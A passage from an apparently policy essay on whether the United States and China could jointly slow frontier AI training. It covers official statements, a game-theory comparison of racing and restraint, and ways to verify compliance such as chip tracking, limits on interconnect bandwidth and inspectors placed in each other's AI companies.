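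Official Chinese statements are more favourable to cooperation but do not mention a slowdown. The state news agency Xinhua described AI talks held in September as candid and constructive (China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). It also reported that President Xi told Trump at the Shenzhen meeting that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

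In September the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two governments also expected to share their methods for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). He later said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, though neither government put this in a written statement. At the same time, he said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

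None of this limits training. IFP recommends using the talks to prepare ways for each country to check the other, which would be useful even if neither has yet decided to slow down.

### Whether each country would race regardless

Carlsmith argues that if racing is dangerous enough, the United States and China need not be in the prisoner's dilemma that many people assume, in which each gains by racing whatever the other does. In his example, the risk of human extinction is 50 per cent if a country races alone, 60 per cent if its rival races alone, and 10 per cent if both hold back.

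Suppose that a government values winning the race at 100, sharing the benefits at 70, losing at 40 and extinction at 0, and that each country is equally likely to win if both race. The table compares Carlsmith's risks with much lower ones, in which racing carries a 5 per cent risk of extinction and joint restraint a 1 per cent risk.

| The government's view of racing | Its choice | Result if the rival holds back | Result if the rival races |
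|---|---|---|---|
| Very dangerous | Hold back | 63 | 16 |
| | Race | 50 | 33 |
| Slightly dangerous | Hold back | 69 | 38 |
| | Race | 95 | 67 |

*Expected value to one government, with invented values for the outcomes.*

A government that considers racing very dangerous does best by copying its rival, much as players in the coordination experiments did best by matching the lowest number in their group. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. If a government considers racing only slightly dangerous, it does better by racing whether or not its rival does.

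With these values, and a 10 per cent risk under joint restraint, a government would keep to a joint slowdown only if it thought that racing alone carried a risk above 37 per cent. If it were less averse to losing, and valued a rival's victory at 80 and a shared outcome at 90, the threshold would fall to 19 per cent. Better relations between the two countries could therefore make a halt possible even if their governments thought racing was less risky.

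Trump's description of AI as almost completely good suggests he is far from either figure. Carlsmith warns that a leader who doubts the danger may race no matter what others do, and may not even want a joint slowdown. He adds that assuming the other side will cheat can itself cause a race.

### How two rivals could check each other

Inspectors could start by using the chip companies' production and sales records to follow chips from the factory to declared data centres, as under the MIRI agreement. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because many small sites can work together on one training run.

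Next, inspectors would visit the data centres to count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none were removed. Governments could begin this immediately. Inspectors could visit less often if the chips reported their own location, but a country that extracted a chip's secret digital key could fake that chip's location.

Counting chips does not show what they are being used for. One solution is to limit the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry a chatbot's answers, but not the much larger flow of data needed to train a model across many groups. Inspectors could check the cables without reading any code.

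Choussat and Khoja also propose that the US and China place inspectors in each other's AI companies. The inspectors could read internal messages, code and records of computing jobs, and question employees, but could not change anything. AI companies already keep much of this information for their own use. With this access, inspectors could enforce detailed rules, such as a ban on letting AI systems run their own research.

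Checking is easier when sites are few and large. If 1,000 large data centres each needed ten inspectors, the two countries would need 10,000 between them. Fewer than ten companies do the largest training runs, so a few hundred more inspectors could probably cover those companies.

### How much remains untested

Choussat and Khoja conclude that a slowdown requires only a political decision, not new technology. Scher and Thiergart write that most of the methods they reviewed need years of research. The two views are compatible because the unfinished methods are mainly meant to reduce how much access each country must give the other. A government willing to open its companies to a rival's inspectors could do without many of these methods.

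Choussat and Khoja argue that AI companies are already so easy to spy on that inspections would reveal little more. Carlsmith accepts that this may be true but expects national security officials, especially in the leading country, to resist inspections. He also sees a difficulty with agreements that let developers continue once they have shown that their next model is safe. To judge the evidence, foreign inspectors might have to learn how the model works, and they could pass that knowledge to a secret project at home. Inspectors would need to learn less under an agreement that stopped training altogether.

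Rival states have not yet tried these inspections on each other. Choussat and Khoja cite the American and Soviet, later Russian, inspectors who counted nuclear warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. This is good evidence that enemies can admit inspectors when both want an agreement, but weaker evidence that AI inspections would catch cheating, because inspectors can count warheads, while a banned training run can look much like a permitted one.

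Military sites are the hardest to inspect. Someone who can see enough of a military computer's work to rule out training might also see war plans or intelligence. If the two governments exempted these sites, either could move a forbidden project into one. They could limit the number of chips at each exempt site and let inspectors check only its connections to the outside. The limit would have to be far below the number needed for a dangerous training run, and fall as training methods improved.

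Overall, Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing the most dangerous AI for at least a few years by controlling computing power. He is much less hopeful about preventing it for decades, because a government could hide research into better methods more easily than it could hide a data centre. But he thinks the first few years would be the most valuable for safety research.

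### Whether two governments are enough

The United States and China could stop most frontier training by themselves, because nearly all the leading developers are in those two countries. To check the chip supply, they would need help from other governments. TSMC's records are in Taiwan, and SK Hynix's and Samsung's are in South Korea. The Netherlands and Japan control much of the equipment that a third country would need to build new fabs.

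The number of governments that must agree depends on what the plan requires of them. Sharing sales records would be a small burden for Taiwan and South Korea. Cutting chip production, or switching it to the inference-only chips of the hardwired pause, would affect some of their largest companies, and they would probably expect compensation. China also claims Taiwan and objects to treating it as a state, so TSMC might have to provide its records under a contract, without Taiwan signing a treaty.

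Scher and Thiergart note that export controls can keep AI chips in fewer countries, so that fewer governments need to join an agreement. But countries that cannot buy chips have less reason to support one.

### Events that would be informative

Anthropic has to decide in January 2027 whether to start training its next model. If it waited longer while a competitor released a better model, it would accept a loss that no leading company clearly accepted in 2026. Starting on time would be harder to interpret, because the company might have met its own standard. If it started early because a rival was catching up, that would be evidence against voluntary restraint.

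A law from Congress that blocked a profitable training run, and that the company obeyed, would be stronger evidence that a halt is feasible. Even one exchange of visits, in which American and Chinese inspectors counted the chips in a large data centre in each other's country, would show more than another joint statement.

A halt would look less feasible if either country refused visits even to civilian data centres, or if a newspaper discovered a large secret cluster that inspectors had missed. It would also look less feasible if a developer outside both countries reached the frontier during a slowdown, because agreement between the two governments would then no longer be enough.

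A serious violation would be the most informative event. If the other side caught it quickly, and the violator shut the project down without the agreement collapsing, the case for a halt led by a few parties would be much stronger than it is now. A first year with no detected violations would be weaker evidence, because the inspectors might have missed something.
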